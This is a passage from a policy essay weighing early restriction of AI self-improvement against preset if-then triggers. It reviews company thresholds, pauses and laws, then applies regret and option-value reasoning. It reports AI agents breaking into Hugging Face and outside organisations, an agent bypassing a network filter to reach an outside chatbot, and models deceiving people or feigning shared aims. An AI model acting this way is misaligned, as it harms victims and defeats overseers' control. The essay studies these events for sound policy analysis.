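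Both of these changes are reversible for now. A company can slow its code merges until human reviewers catch up, or keep using an older model whose reasoning it can read. Expertise would take longer to restore, because a laboratory would have to train researchers who can judge the work without AI help, or hire them from competitors, which might have lost the same skills.

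## Preset triggers and the time a response takes

People can repair weakened oversight only if someone orders the repairs in time. Premise 4 is that nobody will, because a response takes longer than the warning allows. The main alternative to restricting AI self-improvement now is a preset trigger. A developer or government sets a threshold, writes down what it will do when AI crosses it, and carries on as before until then.

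### Deciding beforehand

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, set out the best-known version of this idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) gave the general form, in which the developer of an AI model with capability X must have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment if necessary. For example, if a model could talk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to make sure ordinary users couldn't get that help.

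Part of the appeal is political, because people who disagree about when, or whether, the capability will arrive can sign the same commitment, which requires nothing until it does. Companies took up the idea quickly. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had announced they would have one by the 2025 AI summit in France.

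Preset triggers also address premise 4. Without a plan, someone has to notice the change, others have to agree on what it means, managers or officials have to choose a response, and staff have to carry it out. Suppose these steps take 4, 6, 6 and 1 months, and there are 12 months between the first detectable sign and the point of no return. The response arrives after 17 months, which is too late. With a preset trigger, people have already done the middle two steps, so the response arrives after 5 months.

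That holds only if the trigger fires at the first sign of a speed-up. If its drafters, worried about false alarms, require the speed-up to last another eight months, the response takes 13 months and is again too late. So whether a trigger allows a response in time depends largely on its wording.

### The thresholds for self-improvement

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement when, compared with what OpenAI's researchers had in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI then has to tighten its security.

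The framework's Critical level covers fully automated AI research and has two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a speedup, sustained for several months, in which a whole generation of model improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

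If "several months" means four, OpenAI would make as much progress as in 20 months at the 2024 pace before the lagging indicator was triggered. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calls this indicator too permissive and impossible to measure, since OpenAI has defined neither a generation nor "several months". OpenAI also judges its own compliance. In the technical document for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only one of the three categories that no outside evaluator had tested.

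The essay proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. This trigger would be clearer, but it depends on a test that can measure such long tasks. Two months of work is over 300 hours, and the longest task in METR's tests last spring took 30 hours. The problem may be getting worse. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from tests of public models that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

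Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, has two thresholds for AI research. AI reaches the first when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost. The second applies once developers have used AI to make progress substantially faster than its historical rate, so it takes effect only after a speed-up.

Anthropic has revised its threshold more often. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lists the changes. The first policy, in 2023, set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without help. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint, which would lead to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards, and added a threshold for AI research. According to ETO AGORA's archived copy, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would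 cross the AI research threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or cause "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of effective computing power. Anthropic split these into two thresholds in March 2025.

By February 2026 the lower one was close. Anthropic (2026) recorded in its public log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later Anthropic published a complete rewrite of the policy, and by July the entry-level threshold was gone. Some of its substance survived, because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on sabotage and other risks whether or not a model crosses a line. But the remaining threshold for AI research comes later. Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

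- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely.

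In the policy's example of a doubling, a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing and a threefold improvement in algorithms, so effective computing power grows ninefold. Twice that progress would be about 81-fold growth in a year.

In July Anthropic added that a constant pace of progress does not meet its threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI. It reasons that such a trend may continue. But if a chip shortage halved a laboratory's pace and AI doubled it again, the laboratory would owe half its progress to AI, and its pace could jump once the shortage ended. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

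METR found that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled while AI was still mainly assisting people. The table shows which of these thresholds a laboratory in that position would cross.

| Threshold | Condition | Fires if AI assistance doubles the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Every researcher has the equivalent of a capable engineer as assistant | Probably |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | AI agent better than human research scientists | No |
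| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | A model generation in a fifth of the time, for several months | No |
| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do all the work of any AI research team | No |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster | Probably, but afterwards |
| Anthropic, replacement | AI can replace all research staff | No |
| Anthropic, doubling | Twice the old rate, observed or expected | Yes, and beforehand if Anthropic forecasts it |

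Four of the seven triggers would miss it, including the tests of full automation, which look most like early warnings. The High level would probably be reached, but it requires better security and doesn't limit the research.

### A pledge and its revision

A threshold also needs a response that the company will carry out. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, lists a commitment to pause development among the old policy's main features, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in its February 2026 rewrite.

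Anthropic gave competition as the reason. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their influence and ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone.

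At the AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour, test systematically whether its models are safe, and publish risk reports with outside review. None of these plans slows research. Anthropic promises to delay development if needed in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, and this promise lapses once it loses that lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and it must then delay until it does as well as they do. Anthropic promises no delay if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the case that most worries advocates of restriction. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing outside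 those two situations.

Karnofsky, who had popularised if-then commitments, supported the change. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, he now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers ambitious public goals. In his post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and that the company had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post replied that Anthropic employees had repeatedly told him to treat the policy as an explicit commitment and to hold the company to it.

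Both can be right about what people wrote and said, and the episode still counts against voluntary triggers. The pledge was meant for a time when the danger was close and competitors were not holding back, and Anthropic withdrew it as that time approached. This gives only limited support to early restriction, though, because competition would put the same pressure on a company that restricted itself early. The episode supports rules that apply to every developer, but it doesn't show whether those rules should take effect now or at a threshold.

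Revisions can also reflect learning. Anthropic dropped its 2023 threshold for self-copying as an automatic trigger because it decided that the abilities in question did not need the stronger safeguards. The essay *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* is more suspicious of such changes. It considers what triggers people would have written in 2020, and suggests that one would have been AI that deceives people or pretends to share their aims. Since models have now done this or come close, the essay concludes that companies should pause. The weakness of this test is that nobody wrote those triggers, and a person in 2020 might have been wrong about which behaviour was dangerous. But a company would publish much the same explanation whether it moved a threshold because it had learned more or because the threshold had become inconvenient.

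In October 2024, Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It instead required a reasoned case that its models were far enough from the threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict. A critic wrote in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that whether the policy's conditions had been met now depended on the personal judgement of executives. The same revision lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter schedule had led to rushed work. If AI progress doubled in speed, six months would bring as much progress as a year did before.

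### Pauses after the summer's incidents

Companies have stopped work quickly when something went visibly wrong. By 20 July 2026, OpenAI had found that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face on 11–13 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. On 31 August it wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

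OpenAI responded faster to the next incident. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

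These pauses are evidence against the strongest form of premise 4. Companies with a great deal of money at stake stopped valuable work within days or weeks, though no law required it. But the pauses followed break-ins and escapes, not the crossing of a threshold for AI research. Those incidents had victims and dates, and managers could see what had to be fixed. A speed-up in research harms nobody at first, and even METR's staff, who had the data, disagreed about its size.

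The summer pauses were also partial and short. OpenAI's largest run went ahead less than six weeks after the company identified its agents as the attackers. The repairs may have been quick, or the company may have been in a hurry. Outsiders had little basis for telling which, because OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them.

### What followed METR's findings

METR's report of 5 November was a better test of triggers, because it concerned a speed-up and no incident had forced a response. Anthropic's responses appeared first in the documents it had to file for its share sale. Zinner (2026) compared the successive versions in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, five days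 after METR published, it declared that it had met its threshold for AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

Premise 2 holds that clear signs come late, and in this case Anthropic used a forecast to act on its own threshold before it had confirmation from its current models. It explained that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, which is the usual reason for acting on forecasts. But readers can't check this forecast, because Anthropic didn't publish which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the evidence it had kept out of METR's report. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

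The declaration had few immediate consequences. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. The day before the declaration, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed it, though the company was uncertain. The company itself had met the threshold, but no released model had. Anthropic told investors it was still evaluating the implications.

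On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive announced more concrete steps. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that people should slow AI development enough to steer it safely, but that stopping it was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) lists what Anthropic had decided:

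- It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
- It has delayed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and will delay further if safety and security work is not ready.
- It has postponed the full internal use of one frontier model.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public so that safeguards could keep up. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, and that it had let the company move staff to security, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems.

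The waiting period is the only one of these steps aimed directly at the feedback loop, and its effect depends on how long an improvement cycle already takes. In the earlier illustration from Burtsev's model, each six-month cycle multiplied an improvement by 1.5, giving about 2.3-fold growth in a year. Adding 14 days to each cycle reduces this to about 2.1-fold, and adding 90 days, the top of the 60-to-90-day range that Amodei wants lawmakers to require, reduces it to 1.7-fold.

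The wait would matter more if cycles became very short. If everything else took no time, a 14-day wait would allow 26 cycles a year and a 90-day wait only four. But neither wait changes the factor of 1.5, so a self-sustaining process would slow down but remain self-sustaining. Researchers could also keep using the previous model during the wait.

Amodei thinks AI may soon be able to build its successors without human intervention, so he proposes a limit that takes effect before that capability exists. He rejects a pause, and this limit is a mild form of early restriction.

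Critics doubted that the steps were significant. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) notes that only Anthropic knows the original training date and will see when training starts. Anthropic had already told investors of a delay of more than a month in its October filing, before METR published its public report, so the delay can't have been a response to that report. Anthropic exempts safety and security research from the 14-day wait and decides for itself which work qualifies. Its September and November models came out on schedule. Even this critic believes Anthropic did move the date, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk.

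Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), is more sympathetic but asks how anyone would enforce such rules. He expects that a company could meet a legal duty to report risks while revealing little, and points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another as its real policy. He also doubts that the evaluators now working inside AI companies have the access they were promised. Companies have trade secrets to protect, and he writes that even well-meaning ones find full access expensive and annoying.

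### How long governments take

Public pressure grew quickly in the autumn. On 12 September, Amodei asked for evaluators with employee-like access inside every company, for democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of AI together, and for coordination with China. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed a slowdown, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed. Heads of state called for control of frontier AI later that month.

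On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The signing came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay. But the accord is voluntary, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

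Binding rules take much longer. The table compares recent laws with the companies' own responses. The last column shows how long the progress made during each delay would have taken at the pace of 2024 and most of 2025, assuming AI now improves twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic.

| Response | From | To | Time taken | Progress meanwhile, at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for makers of general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | In effect, August 2025 | 51 months | 8.5 years |
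| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | In effect, January 2027 | 22 months | 3.7 years |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | In effect, January 2026 | 12 months | 2 years |
| OpenAI's August pause | Agents identified, 20 July | Announced, 18 August | 29 days | 2 months |
| Anthropic's new limits | METR's report, 5 November | Announced, 30 November | 25 days | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's September pause | Escape, 20 September | Announced by 25 September | 5 days | 10 days |

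The comparison is a little unfair to legislators, who did not treat these bills as emergencies. The original EU proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them later. These times also overstate how long a response would take under a preset trigger, because the law would pass before AI crossed the threshold and only enforcement would have to be fast.

But that works only if the slow part starts early enough. None of these laws limits the use of AI to build AI. At California's speed, a federal bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If Todd's extrapolation holds, Claude might by then be close to automating all of Anthropic's research. Laws can also be delayed after they pass. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on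 AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Amodei wants federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and wider rules on the pace of AI. He would let states set stricter rules and would keep companies liable for harm. People who think a trigger is enough and people who want an immediate ban have nearly the same task, since both need a law soon, but they disagree about what the law should do when it first takes effect.

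### What a trigger would need

The record supports two readings. An optimist can point out that companies stopped work within days of incidents, that Anthropic declared its threshold met based on a forecast, and that its chief executive then asked for binding limits on his own company. On this reading, late action is possible and premise 4 is too pessimistic. A pessimist can point out that each company chose what to pause, for how long and on what evidence, and that the one explicit promise to stop disappeared when it was about to matter. Both accounts are accurate, but I think the pessimist's is stronger on reliability, because the argument for waiting depends on a response that people can count on, and a few good decisions by the companies concerned don't provide that.

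A preset trigger could replace early restriction only if it took effect while people still direct the research. Thresholds for full automation come too late, since progress at Anthropic doubled without full automation. Anthropic's policy suggests that developers might add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry lighter requirements. One candidate is how much more each new model adds to research than the last, which also shows whether the loop is becoming self-sustaining. But nobody knows how long before the point of no return any given threshold would be crossed. A cautious drafter would set the threshold low, and AI has already crossed a low enough one, which would make the trigger an immediate restriction.

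An outside evaluator would have to judge whether AI had crossed the preset threshold, and would need continuous access to the company's internal data and the right to publish its conclusion. METR had such access for eleven weeks but could not publish most of its best evidence. The threshold would also have to be a number the evaluator could check. Anthropic's doubling rule comes close to providing one, but it doesn't specify how much of a doubling AI must cause or how likely further acceleration must be.

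The response would have to restrain research whether or not competitors agree. Better logs and security may make continued research safer, but they don't give anyone more time. Anthropic dropped its pledge because of competition, and only a rule that binds all the leading developers would remove that reason. Anthropic's policy names outside regulation as the best way to carry out its recommendations. An American law would still leave out Chinese laboratories, which weakens a preset trigger and an immediate restriction equally.

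Staff would also need to be able to carry out the response at short notice. A company that depends on AI agents would need to know which work to stop, which older model to fall back on, and who has the authority to order these changes. A rehearsal would show whether this takes hours or months. Chan and colleagues propose preparing ways to pause particular research workloads, which would let governments practise too.

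Finally, the rule would have to state in advance what ends the restriction. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and Anthropic will start its next run when it is satisfied with its progress. Such conditions return the decision to the people who most want to resume, when they are losing the most by stopping.

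## Irreversible loss and the regret of acting too early or too late

The choice between a preset trigger and an immediate restriction depends on which mistake would be worse. A government might restrict AI self-improvement and learn later that nothing would have gone wrong, or it might hold off and lose control for good. Premise 5, that nobody can undo the loss, concerns only the second mistake, but an advocate also has to weigh the first. Decision theorists and environmental economists have studied this kind of problem for decades.

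### Two mistakes and their costs

Let c be the burden of a restriction, including slower research, delayed medicines and the work of enforcement. Let L be the loss from a runaway, meaning AI research that permanently escapes human control. Assume at first that a restriction always prevents a runaway, that its burden is c whether or not a runaway would have happened without it, and that people who wait get no warning of a runaway.

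| Loss | If a runaway would come | If no runaway would come |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | c | c |
| Wait | L | 0 |

Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice in the same circumstances. If a runaway was coming, restricting was best, so waiting has a regret of L − c, where L is the loss from the runaway and c is the loss from restricting. If none was coming, waiting was best, and restricting has a regret of c.

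| Regret | If a runaway would come | If no runaway would come | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict now | 0 | c | c |
| Wait | L − c | 0 | L − c |

The minimax regret rule is to choose the act whose worst regret is smallest. Under this rule, restriction is the better choice if c is smaller than L − c, or equivalently, if c is less than half of L.

Suppose L is 1,000 and c is 20. These numbers, like the losses and probabilities in later examples, are invented only to show how the parts of the decision affect one another. The worst regret is 20 for restricting and 980 for waiting, so restricting is much better by this measure.

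This rule is appealing because people can apply it without knowing how likely a runaway is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that ordinary decision theory works best when people can attach probabilities to the possible outcomes. Researchers don't yet know whether the returns parameter r is above 1, so the probability of a runaway is hard to estimate reliably. But the rule gives the same answer whether that probability is one in two or one in a million. It would also recommend a restriction that caused a loss of 499, almost half the loss from the disaster.

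Adding a third option can also reverse the order in which minimax regret ranks the first two. Suppose the government could subsidise AI self-improvement, which would bring a gain of 1,000 if no runaway came and a loss of 1,000 if one did. People who restricted and then found there was no danger would now regret missing that gain. The worst regret becomes 1,020 for restricting, 1,000 for waiting and 980 for subsidising. Subsidising now ranks first, and waiting ranks above restricting, though neither of those two options has changed. Restricting ranks first again only if the subsidy's possible gain is below 960. An advocate who relies on minimax regret therefore has to believe that the possible gains from speeding up self-improvement are smaller than the possible loss.

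The alternative is to compare expected losses. If p is the chance of a runaway when nobody restricts, the expected loss is p × L from waiting and c from restricting. When p is 5%, waiting has an expected loss of 50 and restricting has a loss of 20, so restricting is still better. At 2% the two are equal, and below that waiting is better.

### What a warning is worth

So far people who wait have had no chance to change their minds. Let q be the chance that, if a runaway is coming, a warning arrives early enough for people to restrict, and that the restriction then works. People who wait and get the warning pay 20 instead of 1,000. The expected loss from waiting is then

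0.05 × (1,000 × (1 − q) + 20 × q) = 50(1 − q) + q.

The expected loss from waiting falls to 20, the same as the loss from restricting now, when the probability of a timely warning, q, is about 0.61. Restricting now is better only if q is lower than that. A critic who thinks q is higher can therefore reject the advocate's case while agreeing about everything else, including how terrible a runaway would be.

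A q of 0.61 is harder to reach than it may seem because three steps must all succeed. Evidence has to arrive in time, officials have to agree on what it means and order a restriction, and companies have to be able to carry out the order. If each step has an 85% chance of success, independent of the others, q is about 0.61.

Restrictions may also fail. Suppose a restriction works only half the time, whether imposed now or later. Restricting now then has an expected loss of 45, which is 20 for the restriction plus half of the original expected loss of 50. Waiting has an expected loss of 50 − 24q, because a warning prevents much less loss when the restriction that follows may fail. The break-even value of q drops to about 0.21. Advocates who admit that a ban would often fail therefore need to show that a timely warning is quite unlikely.

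| Chance of a runaway if nobody restricts | Restrict now if q is below (restriction always holds) | Restrict now if q is below (restriction holds half the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Never | Never |
| 3% | 0.34 | Never |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At a p of 5%, an early restriction that holds less than 40% of the time is worse than waiting, even if no warning ever comes. But an early restriction might be more likely to hold than a late one, as premise 3 implies, because people who no longer understand the research will find it harder to police. If an early restriction holds 80% of the time and a late one only 50%, the break-even q rises to about 0.83. False alarms would also raise the break-even q, from 0.61 to 0.69 in the original example, if they occurred 20% of the time when no runaway was coming and officials restricted every time.

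Anthropic's 2026 speed-up gives some evidence about q, but both sides can cite it. Outsiders took about 13 months to confirm a doubling, yet the company declared its threshold met while people were directing the research.

### Quasi-option value

Economists made a related argument about land conservation. A government that leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year, but it can't get the same forest back after clearing it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed that if people will learn more in the meantime, the reversible choice has an extra value, called quasi-option value. This holds even for people who aren't averse to risk, since it follows from comparing average outcomes correctly.

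For AI, the irreversible act is letting the process run, so restricting it is what economists would call waiting. Suppose that letting AI build its successors would bring a gain of 10 in the first year, and that nobody could stop the process once it started. After the first year, it would bring either a further gain of 40, with a probability of 80%, or a loss of 100, with a probability of 20%.

Starting now is worth 10 + 32 − 20, or 22 on average. Someone who assumes that nothing will be learned would start now, because starting a year later loses the first year's gain and is worth only 12. But if a year's research will show whether the process is safe, a government can wait and go ahead only if it is. Waiting is then worth 80% of 40, or 32, so it is better than starting now.

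Under the definition that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) defend in *Quasi-Option Value*, the quasi-option value here is 20, the difference between 32 and 12. Someone who had overlooked the chance to learn would need to add this amount to the value of holding off. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses a stricter measure, the gain over the best plan that doesn't wait for information, which gives 10. Adding either figure to a calculation that already allows for learning would count the same benefit twice.

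An action that can't be undone needs a stronger case, but it can still be worth taking. If the first year's gain were 25 instead of 10, starting now would be worth 37 and waiting would still be worth 32. Arrow and Fisher likewise wrote in their original paper that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an act, which people then have to weigh against its costs in the usual way.

The result also has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that uncertainty about irreversible choices favours caution in more cases than economists had thought, but not when people are very unwilling to accept less now for more later.

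### Whether people can learn without doing it

All of this assumes that people will know more later. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay helps only if the later decision will be better informed or the act becomes more worthwhile with time, and that delay can miss a window of opportunity. The OECD adds that people gain nothing by waiting if nothing can resolve their ignorance.

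Fisher and Hanemann distinguish independent learning, in which research can produce the information without the development, from dependent learning, in which only the development produces it. Biologists can find out whether a forest's plants have medicinal uses without cutting the forest down. An oil company finds out whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling. Dependent learning strengthens the case for some development.

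Restricting AI self-improvement would prevent some learning about it but not all. Researchers can use existing systems to study how to read a model's reasoning, or to test whether people notice errors that an AI agent has hidden in a body of research. But laboratories must let AI do the research to learn whether AI researchers run into diminishing returns as fast as people do. A ban would therefore leave the main uncertainty in premise 1 unresolved.

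The best policy also depends on how much development it takes to learn what people need to know. If a small trial would reveal most of it, a small trial is best. Chan and colleagues' suggestion of confining some automated research to networks with no outside connection would fit this policy. If only a full-sized training run is informative, officials would learn little from small trials and might be falsely reassured.

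*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which people learn about a technology both by building it and by waiting. Holding it back now keeps open the option of halting it later if people learn that it is too dangerous. The paper uses the model to defend speed limits, not bans. It also calls the 2023 open letter seeking a pause on "giant AI experiments" premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. The paper dates from June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That attack weakens the first reason but not the second, because building the agents is also how people learned of this danger.

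*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) studies a regulator who knows less than the developer, as governments know less than AI laboratories. She sets a limit on how far development may go. As she learns, she raises the limit if she thinks further learning is worth the risk and lowers it if she becomes more worried. The paper finds this rule optimal for a regulator who prepares for the worst case about what the developer is learning, and compares it to regulatory sandboxes, in which governments let companies try new financial products under supervision.

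Even if a pause is a good idea, the best moment for it may not be now. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of the same length that begin at different dates, each followed by the same development. Safety knowledge gained in an early pause can protect more of the later development. But stronger models can make safety research more productive, and knowledge gained later has less time to go out of date. Existing systems also remain a risk during the pause, so a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe only if the protection it brings afterwards outweighs that risk. Advocates of early restriction can accept all of this and still object that waiting for the most productive moment may mean missing the last chance to pause.

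### Irreversibility on both sides

Critics can also use the economics of irreversibility. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two kinds of irreversibility with opposite implications for when to act. Pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. But a policy also has unrecoverable costs, such as the money firms spent on machines they then have to scrap, which are a reason to wait until people know the policy is worthwhile.

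Pindyck's model shows how strong the second reason can be. In it, the harm done by each unit of pollution moves up or down at random, and a government decides when to pay a one-off cost to end the emissions. Without uncertainty, it acts when the harm reaches the level at which benefits equal costs. With uncertainty, it should wait for a higher level. If the interest rate is 4% and the harm has no upward trend but varies by about 20% a year, the government should wait until the harm is twice the break-even level. If the harm varies by 40% a year, it should wait until the harm is nearly four times that level.

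Pindyck's model fits AI badly in one respect. In it, a government that waits a year gets another year of pollution but can still act the year after, which is impossible after a point of no return. The more seriously someone takes premise 5, the less Pindyck's result applies. Still, his result shows that uncertainty alone is not an argument for early restriction, though public debate often assumes it is.

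Charles Kolstad's work makes the same point about climate policy. According to Pindyck, Kolstad found that faster learning is a reason to pollute less at first if a policy has no unrecoverable costs, but that it can justify either more or less pollution if the policy has such costs. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, describes a tension between emitting less today, in case the damage proves permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless. According to *Option values and the timing of climate policy*, early action is better if the value of keeping the climate option open, plus the cost of having to catch up later, exceeds the value of keeping the investment option open, plus the cost of having done too much at the start.

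An early restriction on AI research could be hard to reverse, or do damage that is, in three main ways.

*An early restriction may become permanent.* The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* points out that governments rarely repeal regulations. Suppose a restriction costs 20 if officials lift it when they should and 200 if they never do. A 10% chance that it becomes permanent raises its expected cost from 20 to 38 and lowers the break-even q from 0.61 to about 0.25. If the chance of permanence is more than one in six, restricting early has a higher expected cost than waiting, even if no warning will ever come.

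The record on AI so far gives more reason to worry that restrictions will end too early than that they will last too long. The EU postponed some of the AI Act's main duties before they applied, and Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause. A rule that costs the richest companies in the world a lot of money has powerful opponents, so it may be more likely to disappear early. An international ban might be different, because it would need a treaty and inspectors, and the governments that set them up could come to value them for other reasons.

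A restriction may drive the work into secrecy. Companies might continue without reporting it, or the work might move to countries that had not agreed to stop. Conitzer's game-theoretic analysis suggests that one party's restraint may not remove the risk. Secrecy would also lower q, because evaluators can't examine research they don't know exists. If a restriction failed half the time, and hidden research was twice as likely to run away as open research, the average loss from restricting would be 20 + 50, or 70, compared with at most 50 from doing nothing.

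Advocates reply that large training runs need data centres that are difficult to hide, and that embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers would expose many violations. This reply is more convincing for training than for the small experiments and code-writing that make up most AI research, because those look like any other computing. Any trigger for a late restriction would also need verification, so the objection applies equally to late and early restrictions, though an early one gives people reason to cheat for longer.

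A ban may let unused computing power build up. Companies would keep buying chips during the ban and could turn all of them to automated research as soon as it ended. If computing power grew threefold a year, a two-year ban would end with nine times as much as it began with. In the simple model of the feedback loop, research speed is proportional to the number of chips, so each doubling would take a ninth of the time. A first doubling that would have taken six months would take about 20 days. At r = 1.5, the model's infinitely many doublings would fit into just over three months instead of 29. The ban would add two years of delay but remove most of the warning time that followed.

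This is too pessimistic as it stands, because the chips would have arrived without a ban too, and an earlier runaway would have used them as they came. Under a ban on automated research, companies could also still use the chips for customers and human-led research, and some would buy fewer if they couldn't run AI researchers on them. But the danger is greatest when a ban stops automated research while computing keeps growing. Governments could reduce the danger by limiting that growth too, or by ending the ban in steps. They might allow a tenth of a laboratory's computing to go to automated research in the first quarter, a fifth in the next, and so on, with a review before each step.

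### Sunset and review clauses

The usual way to keep a ban from outliving its purpose is to give it an end date. Under a sunset clause, a law expires on a fixed day unless legislators renew it. Under a review clause, the law stays in force, but someone has to reconsider it at set intervals and publish the result. Kolstad's work gives the idea some support. Pindyck reports that Kolstad found temporary emission cuts to be better than permanent ones when people are still learning about the damage.

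In the example above, a sunset clause that cut the chance of a permanent ban from 10% to 2% would lower the expected cost of restricting from 38 to 23.6 and raise the break-even q back to about 0.54. Advocates of restriction therefore have the same strong reason to want such a clause as critics do.

A temporary ban also has drawbacks. Companies would know when it was due to end and could stockpile chips in advance. Legislators who wanted to renew it would have to win another vote after two quiet years had made the danger look exaggerated, and if the ban had worked, they would have no disaster to point to. If the important facts can be learned only by letting AI self-improvement run, officials would know no more at the review than they did when the law was passed.

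A review clause without an end date avoids the second problem but leaves the burden on whoever wants the ban to end. A middle course would be to adjust the law's limit by rules set beforehand, as in *Robust Technology Regulation*. For instance, the limit would rise by a fixed amount if independent evaluators could show by the review date that oversight catches deliberately hidden errors. Otherwise, it would stay the same, and legislators could still repeal it. This would also give companies a reason to pay for the safety research that the ban was meant to allow.

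### The precautionary principle

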